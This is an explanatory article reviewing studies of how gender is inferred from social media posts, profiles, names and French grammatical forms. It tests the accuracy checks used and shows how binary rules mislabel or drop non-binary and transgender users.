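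The annotators in the Twitter study saw more, since they had whole profiles, but they still recorded perceived gender, based on names, pictures and writing. Emmery and colleagues cite research showing that annotators often apply stereotypes wrongly when they guess gender. Their 90% figure therefore measures how often a person's words match an annotator's impression of their gender.

These checks also can't detect lies. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* warns that users can lie in their flairs, and that some people use the same words for sex that others use for gender. An annotator who sees "F" next to a username can confirm that the letter is there, but can't tell whether the user meant sex or gender.

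Some checks leave out the people whose gender the rules are most likely to get wrong. Jagfeld and colleagues sampled 116 of the users whose age or gender their patterns had found, and annotators identified one as transgender. The accuracy test used only the 100 users labelled masculine or feminine. Tags such as "[17f]" gave a gender for 94 of these and were right for 92 (97.9%).

Leaving out the one transgender user hardly changed the result. If the rule had labelled that user wrongly, accuracy would have been 92 of 95, or 96.8%. But the sample gives a poor idea of how many transgender people are in the dataset, whose users had written more than 10,000 posts in each of four forums for transgender people.

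One of the highest figures for any rule comes from a study with the same kind of restriction. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports 98.5% precision for gender labels taken from Reddit flairs containing "/f/" or "/m/". The analysis included only users who specify a binary gender, to keep the dataset balanced. The figure shows that "/f/" nearly always means female, but it is little evidence of how accurate a two-value gender column would be for all users.

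A small group can have a very high error rate without much effect on overall precision. Suppose 2% of labeled users are non-binary, and the rule is right about 97% of the labeled men and women. It is wrong about every non-binary user, so its overall precision is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%.

The measured precision may be higher than that. If annotators accept the label of every non-binary user, as they would accept Robin's, they count those errors as correct, and the measured precision is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 1, or about 97%.

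Better-informed annotators would help, but they would also need a bigger sample. If 2% of labelled users are non-binary, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none. The chance is 36% for a sample of 50, the number of posts that Tigunova and colleagues checked for gender. Samples of these sizes would include only one or two non-binary people on average, too few to estimate an error rate. A random sample would need 2,500 labelled users to include about 50 who are non-binary.

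The 2% is an assumption. The true share among labelled users could be lower, because many non-binary people never write "I'm a girl" or "I'm a guy" and so the rules don't label them. It could also be higher, and if 15% of the labelled users in some forum were non-binary, the same rule would have a precision of 82% there. A precision figure from one forum may therefore not hold in another, even if the rule and the writing style are the same.

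An easier check would be to search labelled users' other posts for phrases such as "I'm non-binary" and count the matches. The count would be rough, because some matches would be false and many non-binary people would never have written such a phrase. But the search would look for the errors directly, which a random sample of 100 does not.

### Who states a gender

Even perfect labels would cover only the people who chose to state a gender. Emmery and colleagues acknowledge that their SOBR corpus relies on users who are comfortable sharing this information. If those users write differently from everyone else, a study of how women write would describe only women who are willing to state their gender.

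Whether people state their age or gender depends partly on a forum's customs. Cannon and colleagues found the writer's age or gender in 90% of posts on r/relationships and 64% on r/AmItheAsshole. People on r/relationships nearly always gave these details near the start of a post, while those on r/AmItheAsshole often gave them only for the people they were writing about.

People also have reasons to mention their gender. Faleńska, Vecchi and Lapesa (2024), in *Self-reported Demographics and Discourse Dynamics in a Persuasive Online Forum*, point out that stating such details can make a writer more credible by showing experience of the subject. A woman has more reason to say she is a woman when arguing about maternity leave than when asking about a graphics card. Keyword rules will therefore find more of the people who discuss subjects where gender matters.

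Hou and colleagues compared the r/AmItheAsshole users who had stated their age and gender with the rest. Among people who both posted and commented, the first group averaged more posts (2.12 against 1.57), slightly more comments (28.9 against 26.3) and longer comments (350 characters against 313). Hou and colleagues saw no strong difference between the groups.

The comparison is reassuring about activity, and some of the difference in posts would appear anyway, because each post gives the rule another chance to find a match. But it leaves out the 70% or so of the forum's 2.4 million users who only comment, and who could not receive a label because the method takes gender only from posts. The method labeled about 15% of users who had posted at least once, compared with 4% of all users.

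Activity also doesn't show whether men and women are equally likely to state their gender. Women make up 69% of the labelled users, which could mean that the forum is 69% female and both groups state their gender at the same rate, or that the forum is evenly split and women state theirs 2.2 times as often. Choosing between these explanations would take a survey of users the rule did not find.

Two studies of Twitter found clearer differences. In the racial groups that Wood-Doughty and colleagues identified, 49% to 56% of users had switched on location sharing, compared with 33% of a random sample of a million users. The identified users also mentioned other users in about 60% of their tweets, compared with 22% in the random sample. Some of the gap may come from bots and spam accounts in the random sample, and the researchers could not separate the effect of belonging to a group from the effect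 of choosing to state it. In *What are your pronouns*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) could distinguish users who state their pronouns from those who do not by their posts and sharing activity.

In the 2017 Twitter study, the existing word list for guessing gender was right for 79.6% of the crowdworkers' collection but only 66.8% of the users found by keywords, slightly worse than always answering "female". Wrong labels explain part of the drop. If 10% of the keyword labels are wrong at random, a program that is right 80% of the time will seem right about 74% of the time. The rest may arise because people who announce their gender write differently from the people in the older collection, though the collections also differ in other ways, such as when the researchers gathered them.

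The most direct test of this kind of selection comes from mental health research. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained a program to recognise people with schizophrenia, using posts by 412 Twitter users who had publicly said they had been diagnosed with it. The program did well on similar users but poorly on 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis. Having clinicians remove doubtful claims of a diagnosis improved the results, but a program trained on patients still did much better.

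The comparison with gender is loose, because a clinician can confirm a diagnosis but the best evidence of a person's gender is their own account. Ernala and colleagues also used data from both Twitter and Facebook, so the change of site may account for part of the gap. But their program's good score on people who had announced a diagnosis did not predict its score on patients, and a gender program tested only on people who announce their gender could fail in the same way.

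Weighting does not solve this problem, because it gives more weight to the men who stated their gender and none to the men who did not.

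## How transgender, non-binary and gender-fluid people describe themselves in writing

Most people of any gender never write a sentence that a keyword rule can use to infer their gender. When transgender, non-binary and gender-fluid people do describe their gender, a rule with only two labels can mishandle what they write.

### No match, deletion and wrong match

A binary rule misses some users because their wording doesn't match it. "I'm enby" (from the initials of "non-binary") contains none of the words on the lists. "I am a trans woman" contains one, but the pattern that Welch and colleagues used, like the one behind RedDust, doesn't allow an extra word between "a" and "woman". Plepi and colleagues allow an adjective there, so their rule would correctly label the same writer a woman.

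Other users drop out of the dataset because their statements contradict each other. Suppose a gender-fluid user has written "I'm a guy" six times and "I'm a girl" five times, each time truthfully. The less frequent gender makes up 45% of the matches, far above the one-fifth limit that Welch and colleagues set, so their rule deletes the user, along with whatever the posts revealed about that person's age, religion and location. By contrast, a user with no gender match can stay in the dataset as "unknown".

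A wrong match leaves the user in the dataset under the wrong gender. For example, a trans man might write "I'm a girl" 40 times before his transition and "I'm a man" 5 times afterwards. The "man" statements are 5 of 45 matches, or 11%. Because that is less than a fifth, the rule treats them as noise and labels him female in all his posts, including the recent ones.

When he writes "I'm a man" for the tenth time, those statements make up 10 of 50, exactly 20%, and the rule removes him from the dataset. It would label him male only after 161 such statements, when the 40 older ones drop below a fifth of the total. The stricter rules behind RedDust and SOBR would remove him after his first "I'm a man".

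The table shows what the one-fifth rule does with six invented users.

| User | Matching statements | Result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans woman who writes "I'm a woman" | 3 female | Female | None |
| Trans woman who writes only "I am a trans woman" | None | Unknown | No match |
| Non-binary person who writes only "I'm enby" | None | Unknown | No match |
| Gender-fluid person | 6 male, 5 female | Deleted | Deletion |
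| Trans man who transitioned while posting | 40 female, 5 male | Female | Wrong match |
| Robin | 1 female | Female | Wrong match |

The trans woman in the first row gets the correct label, so such rules exclude only some transgender people. But the data does not mark her as transgender, so a researcher cannot check whether the rule works as well for trans people as for everyone else.

### The words people choose

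A longer word list would leave fewer users unmatched, and the Gender Census (2025) gives an idea of how long it would need to be. A volunteer runs this annual online survey for people who do not fit solely into "woman" or "man". In 2025, 43,096 people answered, and they could tick as many words for themselves as they liked and type in others.

The most common word was "nonbinary", chosen by 61.7% of respondents, followed by "queer" (56.1%), "trans" (46.5%), "transgender" (41.1%), a group of answers such as "a person" and "I'm just me" (39.7%), "enby" (30.1%) and "genderfluid" (24.4%). A rule that searched only for "nonbinary" would miss at least 38% of respondents, even if they all posted every word they had ticked, and no rule could infer much about gender from "I'm just me".

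Respondents gave 6.1 words each on average. They also typed in 11,924 different entries, about four-fifths of which appeared only once. A short list of common terms would still find many respondents, because people who use a rare word often use a common one too.

The survey also shows how a sincere, up-to-date sentence can produce a wrong match. "Man" and "woman" were among the options until 2023. *Man and Woman, Boy and Girl* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the results, reports averages of 12.7% for "woman" and 10.5% for "man" across nine surveys. In 2023, 54% of the people who ticked either word also ticked "nonbinary". A person who calls herself a non-binary woman may well post "I'm a woman", and a binary rule would then miss that she is non-binary.

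Survey answers are a poor guide to how often people post words for their gender unprompted. In the 2023 Gender Census, 16.1% of respondents ticked "man" when the form offered it. In 2025 the form did not offer it, and 1.1% typed an entry beginning with "man", though some of those were words like "manthing". The census also recruits through social media and word of mouth, and three-quarters of its 2025 respondents were 30 or younger.

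Non-binary users may be more likely than others to mention their gender in their profiles. *Interact and React* (2025) studied contributors to React, a tool for building web pages, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study inferred most people's gender from their names, but a non-binary statement in a profile overrode that inference. Profiles identified 566 users as non-binary, which was more than they identified as women. Women almost certainly outnumber non-binary people among programmers, so the likelier explanation is that first names often signal "woman" but hardly ever "non-binary", which gives non-binary people more reason to state their gender.

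### French, where "I am" reveals gender

English speakers can write "I'm tired" or "I went home" without revealing their gender. In written French this is often impossible. "I went" is "je suis allé" in the masculine and "je suis allée" in the feminine, because a past participle after "je suis" (I am) takes the writer's gender. Many adjectives change too, such as "intelligent" and "intelligente", and so does the indefinite article, which is "un" or "une".

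Some French words, such as "triste" (sad), do not indicate the writer's gender. A writer can also say "je suis une personne française", since "personne" is grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender. These workarounds take effort, and almost none exist for past participles.

A keyword rule for French can use far more sentences than explicit statements like "I am a man". In *Mesurer les inégalités de genre en ligne avec le genre grammatical*, Flesch and Burnett (2025) built a rule that counts the masculine and feminine forms after "je suis" and its variants. The rule labels a writer a woman if there are more feminine forms, a man if there are more masculine forms, and gives no label if there is a tie.

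They tested the rule on 199 Reddit users who had posted age and gender tags, such as "F23". It labelled 155 users, 149 of them correctly, a precision of 96%. They cite a comparison by Ciot, Sonderegger and Ruths (2013), in which a similar rule was right for 90% of the Twitter users it could label, against 76% for a machine-learning program.

Flesch and Burnett then applied their rule to r/france, the largest French-speaking forum on Reddit. To avoid misgendering non-binary people, they first searched for statements such as "je suis non-binaire" and "je suis agenre" (agender) and checked each one by hand. The search found 15 people. The rule sorted the other labelled users into 41,098 men and 5,989 women.

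Two people then went through a random sample of 320 users' profiles and found enough evidence to judge the gender of 236. The rule was wrong about three. One was a man who had written "je suis fière" (I'm proud) with a feminine ending. The other two were non-binary people whom the rule had labelled men. One had used only masculine forms, and the other had used five masculine forms and one feminine.

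Accuracy was 98.7%, but two of the three errors were for non-binary people. If 2 in 236 is typical, about 400 of the 47,102 labelled users are non-binary, and the search found 15 of them. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400. Even 50 is more than three times the number the search found.

### How 398 non-binary writers use French grammar

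Those two errors raise the question of whether non-binary people's writing has any grammatical patterns that a rule could use. Flesch and Burnett (2025), in *Characterizing Non-binary French*, collected posts by people who had explicitly called themselves non-binary. They searched Reddit and three French-language forums for "je suis" followed by a term from a long list, and searched Twitter profiles for the same terms or for hearts or circles in the colours of the non-binary flag. They read every match and removed quotations and expressions of doubt, such as "I don't know if I'm non-binary".

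This gave 398 accounts, 360 of them on Twitter. A program extracted the word after each "je suis", and the researchers and an intern corrected the results by hand. They found 1,564 usable expressions by 137 authors, so almost two-thirds of the accounts had none. They sorted these into four types. "Neutral" expressions show no gender, and "non-binary" ones either combine the masculine and feminine forms or use a newly invented ending.

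| Source | Masculine | Feminine | Non-binary | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 684 | 94 | 16 | 246 | 1,040 |
| Twitter | 128 | 54 | 14 | 69 | 265 |
| madmoizelle.com | 19 | 23 | 57 | 63 | 162 |
| betolerant.fr | 44 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 71 |
| asso-contact.org | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 26 |
| All | 885 | 177 | 96 | 406 | 1,564 |

Masculine forms make up 57% of the total, and non-binary forms 6%. The masculine figure depends heavily on Reddit, where at most 22 people wrote two-thirds of all the expressions. It also doesn't mean most of these writers think of themselves as close to men. French traditionally uses the masculine when gender is unknown or irrelevant, so some may have chosen it as the nearest thing to a neutral form.

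The setting also matters. The posts from madmoizelle.com came from a single discussion about non-binary identities, where writers could expect readers to understand non-binary forms. Seven people there wrote 59% of all the non-binary forms.

To compare individuals, Flesch and Burnett took the 21 authors with at least ten expressions. They set aside the neutral forms and used k-means clustering, which groups people so that each person is as close as possible to their group's average.

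| Group | Authors | Masculine | Feminine | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly non-binary forms | 2 | 22.6% | 10.4% | 67.0% |
| Almost always masculine | 13 | 93.5% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Mixed, with more feminine | 6 | 33.0% | 55.9% | 11.1% |

A rule that counts masculine and feminine forms would label nearly everyone in the middle row a man. Four of the 21 authors used only masculine gendered forms, so no rule based on grammar could distinguish them from men. Both authors in the top row came from madmoizelle.com.

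### Two possible signals

The clearest signal is a non-binary form. A writer can put a full stop between the masculine word and the feminine ending, combining "fatigué" and "fatiguée" (tired) into "fatigué.e". Of the 96 non-binary forms, 72 used a full stop this way, 19 used another punctuation mark, and 5 joined the endings directly, as in "curieuxe" (curious). Activists and linguists have also proposed new endings, such as "amix" for "friend", but none appeared after "je suis" (I am) in this collection.

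Flesch and Burnett think that nearly everyone who uses such forms after "I am" is non-binary, the exceptions being people who are joking, quoting someone or hiding their gender. A rule that looked for these forms should therefore have high precision, but its recall would be low, because only 24 of the 137 authors (17.5%) used any.

The other signal is switching between masculine and feminine. Flesch and Burnett measured it with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when a writer always uses the same form and 1 when the two are equally common. If p is the masculine share of a writer's gendered forms, the entropy is

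H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For example, the misgendered user of r/france used five masculine forms and one feminine. Here p is 5/6, so the two terms of the entropy are 0.22 and 0.43, which add up to 0.65. Flesch and Burnett count values up to 0.3 as low, from 0.3 to 0.7 as medium and above 0.7 as high, so this writer is near the top of the medium group.

They compared 23 non-binary authors with 19 women and 38 men from their earlier Reddit data, all with at least six forms.

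| | Low entropy | Medium entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary authors | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Women | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Men | 29 | 7 | 2 |

High entropy is more common among the non-binary authors (22%) than among women (11%) or men (5%). Women and men sometimes mix masculine and feminine forms too, often because the two sound the same. "Désolé" and "désolée" (sorry) are pronounced identically, so a man can add the "e", or a woman can leave it out, without noticing.

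The measure would be a poor way to detect non-binary writers on an ordinary forum. Suppose 100 of 10,000 writers are non-binary and the rates in the table hold. About 22 of the 100 would be flagged for high entropy, but so would about 7% of the other 9,900, or nearly 700 people. Only about 3% of the flagged writers would be non-binary. The groups in the table are small, so the rates are rough, but non-binary writers would have to be a very large minority of a forum for most flags to be correct.

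The one-fifth rule also deletes almost exactly the writers in the high-entropy group, because entropy passes 0.7 when the rarer form reaches about 19% of the total.

Flesch and Burnett conclude that a rule built on non-binary forms would still misgender most non-binary writers. It would identify only the minority who use those forms and label the rest as men or women by counting their masculine and feminine forms. Flesch and Burnett recommend using grammar only alongside explicit statements of gender, with an "unknown" category for unclear cases.

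All the authors in the collection had announced that they were non-binary. People who never announce this probably use non-binary forms even less often, which would lower the rule's recall.

### Pronouns in Twitter profiles

English grammar gives fewer clues, but many people list their pronouns. Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, started with over 2 billion tweets about Covid-19 posted between January 2020 and November 2021. They searched the tweeters' profiles for any combination of 14 words separated by slashes or commas, including "she", "him", "they" and the newer gender-neutral pronouns "xe" and "ze". They found 2,066,165 users who listed pronouns this way.

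Eight combinations had at least 1,000 users each. Dorn and colleagues sampled up to 600 people from each and collected their recent tweets.

| Pronouns | Users found | Sampled tweets containing profanity |
|---|---|---|
| She | 1,194,565 | 17.1% |
| He | 461,264 | 17.1% |
| She/they | 158,025 | 14.9% |
| They | 132,374 | 15.4% |
| He/they | 77,951 | 15.4% |
| She/he/they | 20,882 | 14.6% |
| They/xe | 1,312 | 13.9% |
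| He/they/xe | 1,015 | 14.2% |

The six groups below "he" contain 391,559 people, or 19% of the total. These figures cover only people who list pronouns, so they are not an estimate of how many Twitter users are non-binary.

The groups are also only loosely connected to gender. Dorn and colleagues stress that pronouns are a proxy for identity. Some non-binary people use "she/her", and some women are happy with either "she" or "they". In a later version of the study, Dorn and colleagues define "non-binary" as using any pronouns other than "she/her/hers" or "he/him/his", and acknowledge that this leaves out transgender people with a binary gender and non-binary people who list no pronouns.

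The uncertainty is greatest for "she/they" and "he/they", which together account for 60% of the people in the six groups. Dorn and colleagues treat all 235,976 of them as non-binary. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* classifies people who use "she/they" as women and people who use "he/they" as men. Both choices will misclassify some people, and the profiles alone cannot show how many.

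Dorn and colleagues found that users with non-binary pronouns had fewer followers and received fewer likes and retweets than a separate comparison group. They also scored every tweet with Detoxify, a program that rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.0009 for "he" and 0.0010 for "she", but 0.0028 for "they/xe" and 0.0032 for "he/they/xe". All four are close to zero, so the typical tweet in every group was not toxic by this measure.

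The non-binary groups in the table used less profanity, so swearing doesn't explain their higher scores. Dorn and colleagues suspect that the program misclassifies ordinary language in queer communities as abuse, though they did not test this. Counting "she/they" users as women and "he/they" users as men, as the study of reproductive rights did, would have moved most of the people in their non-binary groups into the other two.

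### Four classes on a medical forum

*AskDoc* applies a four-class keyword rule to 177,850 posts from January 2020 to May 2022 on r/AskDocs, where people ask doctors for advice. The forum asks everyone to give their age and sex, for example "18M", so over 90% of the posts contain something the rule can match.

| Class | Examples of matching words | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | "male", "guy", "man" | 91,284 | 51.3% |
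| Female | "female", "woman" | 69,391 | 39.0% |
| Trans | "transgender", "MtF", "F2M" | 1,411 | 0.79% |
| Non-binary | "agender", "bigender", "demi gender" | 297 | 0.17% |
| Unknown | None | 15,467 | 8.7% |

These are counts of posts, and the same person may have written several, so the number of trans and non-binary users is probably lower. The words can also refer to someone other than the writer, so a mother who asks about her transgender son could be put in the "trans" class herself.

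A bigger problem is that the classes are mutually exclusive, which treats "trans" as a separate gender from man and woman. By contrast, the Australian Bureau of Statistics lists only man, woman and non-binary person in its 2026 census definition of gender.

*AskDoc* puts "MtF" (male to female) and "F2M" (female to male) in a single "trans" class, which combines trans women and trans men even when their posts state which they are. A trans man who asks about a sprained wrist and writes only "24M" is in the "male" class. The "trans" class therefore contains people who mentioned being trans, probably because it mattered to their medical question, and the "male" and "female" classes contain an unknown number of other trans people.

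"Trans" and "non-binary" overlap as well. In the Gender Census, 61.7% of respondents ticked "nonbinary" and 46.5% ticked "trans", so at least 8% must have ticked both. The overlap is partial, since the Williams Institute found that most non-binary LGBTQ adults in the United States did not identify as transgender. A rule that allows only one value per post has to put a non-binary trans person in one class or the other.

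*AskDoc* reports 97.6% accuracy for gender, measured on 100 random posts. That sample provides almost no evidence about accuracy on the small classes, because it had about an 85% chance of including no posts from the non-binary class and a 45% chance of including none from the trans class.

The small numbers also weaken the study's comparison of how the forum treats each group. Posts in the non-binary class received 1.73 comments on average, compared with 2.07 for men and 2.47 for women, and 43.8% received a reply from someone else, compared with 48.1% for men. *AskDoc* links the lower number of comments to discrimination against non-binary people in healthcare. With only 297 non-binary posts, however, the true reply rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 49%, which includes the men's rate. Posts in the "unknown" class received the most comments, 4.07 on average, so the number of comments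 probably depends on much besides the gender that readers see.

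## Tests that compare gender inference methods on the same people or texts

Most accuracy checks compare one method with one standard, usually an annotator's judgement. When researchers apply several methods to the same people, they can also see where the methods disagree and whether a finding about men and women depends on which method they use.

Suppose Robin has a Twitter account with a picture of a barbell and the pronouns "they/she" in the profile. The voter register lists Robin as female, but a stranger who looks at the account may guess "male". A program that looks up first names will probably give no label, because both boys and girls are named Robin.

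### How often the methods agree

*Categorizing the non-categorical* (Shugars et al., 2024) compares three ways of labelling the gender of users on X, formerly Twitter: the sex listed in their voter record, the pronouns or gendered words in their profile, and the judgement of people who looked at the account. The users came from a panel that links X accounts to US voter records, and all were active in 2021. Shugars and colleagues collected the profile words again in 2023, which gave them four sets of labels to compare in pairs.

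They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. The pronouns in a profile often matched the voter file but were less likely to match the coders' guesses, according to *Misidentifying Gender in Online Content May Result in Exacerbating Gendered Disparities*, a Rutgers School of Communication and Information account of the study with comments from Shugars.

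Researchers often treat hand coding as the best available method, and many accuracy figures for keyword rules use it as the truth. But coders judge other people's gender, while voters fill in their own registration forms and users write their own profiles. When a coder and a pronoun rule disagree, the coder may be wrong, and an ordinary accuracy check would count this as the rule's error. The voter file is imperfect too, because it has only two gender values and may be out of date for people who transitioned after registering.

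Several users changed the gendered terms in their profiles over time. Some added or removed a term, and others changed the gender they indicated.

Jagfeld and colleagues compared three methods of inferring gender for Reddit users who reported a bipolar diagnosis. One program used the username, a rule extracted gender from tags such as "[17f]", and a second program used the language of a user's posts. All three methods labeled 195 users, and they agreed on 73.8% of them. The username program and the tag rule agreed on 90.8%, while the language program agreed with either of the others on about 80%.

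The username program was also right every time in the accuracy test, but it labelled only 12 of the test users. It contradicted the person's own tag for about 18 of the 195, so the perfect score was probably luck.

### When the method changes the finding

Shugars and colleagues then compared how much attention accounts got for their posts on X. When they sorted accounts by voter file, men got more than women, but when they sorted by pronouns, people who listed "she/her" tended to get more than people who listed "he/him". People who listed "they/them" or a mixed set such as "he/they" got even less, and that group cannot be identified from the voter file.

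Both results about men and women could be true. For example, posts by 10,000 women might average 9 likes and posts by 10,000 men might average 10. If 500 people in each group list their pronouns, the women among them might average 14 likes and the men 11. A researcher using the voter file would find that men get more likes, while one using listed pronouns would find the opposite, although neither had misclassified anyone.

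Tucker and Jones (2023) found that Twitter profiles listing pronouns used words for left-wing politics and for gender or sexual identity unusually often, and words for religion, sport and finance less often. These users' followers were also more likely than average to list pronouns. A woman who writes "she/her" may therefore have a very different audience from the average woman's.

Mislabelling is a less likely cause of the reversal, because people's pronouns usually match their gender in the voter file. The few people whose pronouns don't match would need very unusual amounts of attention to change the order.

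A second study, by Dorn and colleagues, also found that users with non-binary pronouns received less attention, with fewer followers and likes. Both studies relied on Twitter users who list their pronouns, so neither shows how non-binary users who don't list them fare there.

Shugars told the Rutgers School of Communication and Information that hand coding may still be the best choice for studying how people are treated because of their perceived gender. Describing the result as a finding about the users' actual gender would be a mistake.

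### Coverage against accuracy

The method also affects how many users get a label. In *Beyond names* (2025), Fränti, Järviö and colleagues tried several methods on 343,149 Twitter users, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

Their name method looked for first names in usernames and display names and compared them with government lists from four countries. It assigned a gender only if at least 95% of people with that name were of one sex. A list of surnames helped remove names such as "Williams", which is a surname for 1.6 million people in the US census data and a first name for about 5,300 in the name lists. Two other methods searched profiles for pronouns and for keywords such as "mother", "husband" and "enby".

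The last method was M3, a machine-learning program that gives a probability for each gender. Fränti and colleagues ran it without profile pictures, first accepting whichever gender was more likely and then accepting only predictions with a probability of at least 95%. To estimate accuracy, they compared every method's predictions with labels that students had assigned by reading profiles and posts.

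| Method | Users labelled | Coverage | Accuracy | Labelled female | Wrong labels at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 152,612 | 44% | 72% | 43% | About 42,700 |
| Pronouns | 11,729 | 3% | 96% | 63% | About 500 |
| Keywords | 22,248 | 6% | 84% | 46% | About 3,600 |
| M3, more likely gender | 217,563 | 63% | 65% | 38% | About 76,100 |
| M3, at least 95% sure | 96,322 | 28% | 79% | 26% | About 20,200 |

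The share of women in a single collection of users ranges from 26% to 63%, depending on the method. The students labelled 35% of their accounts female. Fränti and colleagues suggest that women list pronouns more often than men, which would explain the 63%. The 26% comes from the strict version of M3, which uses a higher threshold to get more reliable labels. It kept about 53% of the labels for men but only 30% of those for women.

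M3's 65% is a poor score. If 65% of the accounts belong to men, a program that always answered "male" would also be right about 65% of the time. Fränti and colleagues cite another study in which M3 was right 92% of the time for 82% of users, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the data and on whether it can use pictures.

The name method's 72% is also lower than a 95% threshold might suggest. The threshold applies to how often parents give a name to boys or to girls, but a name in a username may not be the account owner's. A woman could own the account "beatles_john", for example.

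### Students as the standard

Some of the 28% may be the students' errors. Fränti and colleagues say they lack true labels and use the human ones as a "gold standard". They note that people can also fail when a profile has no name or picture.

The students also saw some of the same clues as the programs. If a profile lists "she/her", a student will probably choose "female", as the pronoun rule does. The 96% is therefore weak evidence about the account holder's gender.

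The estimate for pronouns is also based on few people. The results include 1,888 accounts with a student's label. If 3.4% of them listed pronouns, as in the whole collection, the test covered about 64 people, and two or three errors would give a score of 96%.

Non-binary users hardly affect these scores. The students and the pronoun and keyword methods could all label someone non-binary, but Fränti and colleagues mostly report results for two genders because too few users received that label. The pronoun row covers 11,729 users, almost exactly the number the rule labelled female or male, so it seems to leave out the non-binary users.

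Researchers don't need annotators if they can ask people their gender directly. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, a page by Agify, a company that sells gender inference software, describes one such test. Jeffrey Lockhart, Molly King and Christin Munsch asked 19,924 scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals to state their gender, then compared the answers with the output of four gender inference tools. Scholars are easier to survey than anonymous Reddit users, and most publish under their real names, so the test is a better guide to tools that infer gender from names than to keyword rules.

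### Counting "she/they" as female

Even a method that reads only pronouns needs a rule for classifying mixed sets. Fränti and colleagues found 13,447 users who listed pronouns and sorted those users as follows.

| Category | Users | Of whom mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 7,445 | 835 with "she/they" |
| Male | 4,359 | 430 with "he/they" |
| Non-binary | 962 | |
| Unknown | 681 | |

Moving the two mixed sets into the non-binary category would cut the female group by 11% and the male group by 10%, but it would raise the non-binary group from 962 to 2,227, or from 7% to 17% of the people who list pronouns. The choice makes little difference to comparisons of women with men, but it greatly affects any claim about non-binary users.

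An accuracy check by outsiders would not settle which choice is better, since the annotators would have to make the same one.

*Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* also counted "she/they" as female, and treated its profile labels as the ground truth when testing a program that guesses gender from names. The program agreed with the profile labels for 78% of 511,940 users. As a result, labeling a non-binary user named Emily who lists "she/they" as female would count as a correct prediction.

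Most of the disagreement has other causes. The profile rule labelled 315,103 users as women, and the program labelled about 88,000 of them as men. Some of these users may be men who wrote something like "Love my wife and my dogs", in which case the program's label would be correct but would still count as an error, because the test treats the profile labels as the truth. A single accuracy figure cannot separate these cases from real mistakes about names.

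The researchers then used names to infer the gender of 2.9 million users, 44% of them women, compared with 62% in the test group. Their main finding is that women support abortion rights more than men do, especially in conservative states. Random mistakes would make this difference look smaller, so the mislabelling probably did not create it. The study has no result for non-binary users, because the program had no category for them.

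### Guessing gender from writing style

*Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2023) tested three tools that guess a writer's gender from any piece of text, without needing a name, profile or self-description. uClassify is a commercial service trained on 11,000 blogs, half by men and half by women. Readable is a commercial writing tool that can also answer "neutral". Gender Guesser, by HackerFactor, is free and adds up fixed weights for particular words. The makers of Readable and Gender Guesser both claimed about 70% accuracy.

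The test used 660,000 Reddit comments and 2.05 million Tumblr posts. The labels for Tumblr writers came from the gender or pronouns in their profiles. For Reddit, just over 20% of the labels came from the writers themselves. The researchers assigned the rest by forum, so anyone who commented in a forum for men's interests counted as a man.

| Share of texts labelled correctly | Men, Reddit | Women, Reddit | Men, Tumblr | Women, Tumblr |
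|---|---|---|---|---|
| uClassify | 13.4% | 95.1% | 15.5% | 88.8% |
| Readable | 41.0% | 54.7% | 36.9% | 46.2% |
| HackerFactor | 55.2% | 58.5% | 42.8% | 54.4% |

A coin toss would label about 50% of each group correctly. uClassify's high score for women doesn't show skill, because it also labeled almost nine in ten of the men's comments female.

None of the tools can output "non-binary", so every male or female label for a non-binary writer is wrong. uClassify labelled more than 91% of the texts by non-binary writers female on both Reddit and Tumblr, and Readable labelled more than 47% female. HackerFactor labelled 51% male on Reddit and 54% female on Tumblr. Readable labelled 16 to 18% "neutral", which Jaiswal and colleagues regard as the fairest result of the three.

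They conclude that the tools reinforce a stereotype of non-binary people as feminine, but the evidence for this is thin. On Reddit, uClassify's rate of "female" labels for non-binary writers is 91%, between its rates for men (87%) and women (95%). On Tumblr, its rate for non-binary writers is only slightly above both (85% and 89%). uClassify labels most writers of every gender female. The tools do erase non-binary writers, but the figures don't show that they treat these writers as especially feminine.

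Jaiswal and colleagues also warn that police could use such tools to narrow down suspects in online crimes, which would put non-binary people at risk of harassment. They do not report a case of this happening.

### What a non-binary class changed

The team then retrained BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google, to choose between male, female and non-binary. Trained and tested on Reddit comments, it was right 84% of the time overall and 93% of the time for non-binary writers. On Tumblr, it was right 67% of the time overall and 66% of the time for non-binary writers. An existing model can therefore learn to predict a third category from correctly labeled examples alone.

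The scores fell sharply when the model was tested on a site it was not trained on. A version trained on Reddit classified 37% of Tumblr texts correctly, and a version trained on Tumblr classified 38% of Reddit texts correctly. Guessing at random among three equally common classes would be correct 33% of the time.

One explanation is that the model had learned what people discuss in certain forums. Jaiswal and colleagues took their non-binary Reddit comments from seven forums, and one of their examples is about which pronouns a person may use. A model can recognise that topic without learning how non-binary people write about other topics. It would also learn to label a parent asking for advice there as non-binary, because most comments were labelled by forum.

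Another explanation is that the model recognised individual writers. The 343,000 Tumblr posts by men came from only 230 blogs. Jaiswal and colleagues describe splitting the data by comment rather than by writer, so posts by one blogger could appear in both the training and test sets. A model that had learned that blogger's habits would then score well on the test.

Adding examples from the new site improved accuracy a great deal. After training on Tumblr and then on 5,000 Reddit comments from each group, the model classified 77% of Reddit comments correctly, including 90% of those by non-binary writers and 72% of those by men and women. Training on Reddit first and Tumblr second reached only 52%.

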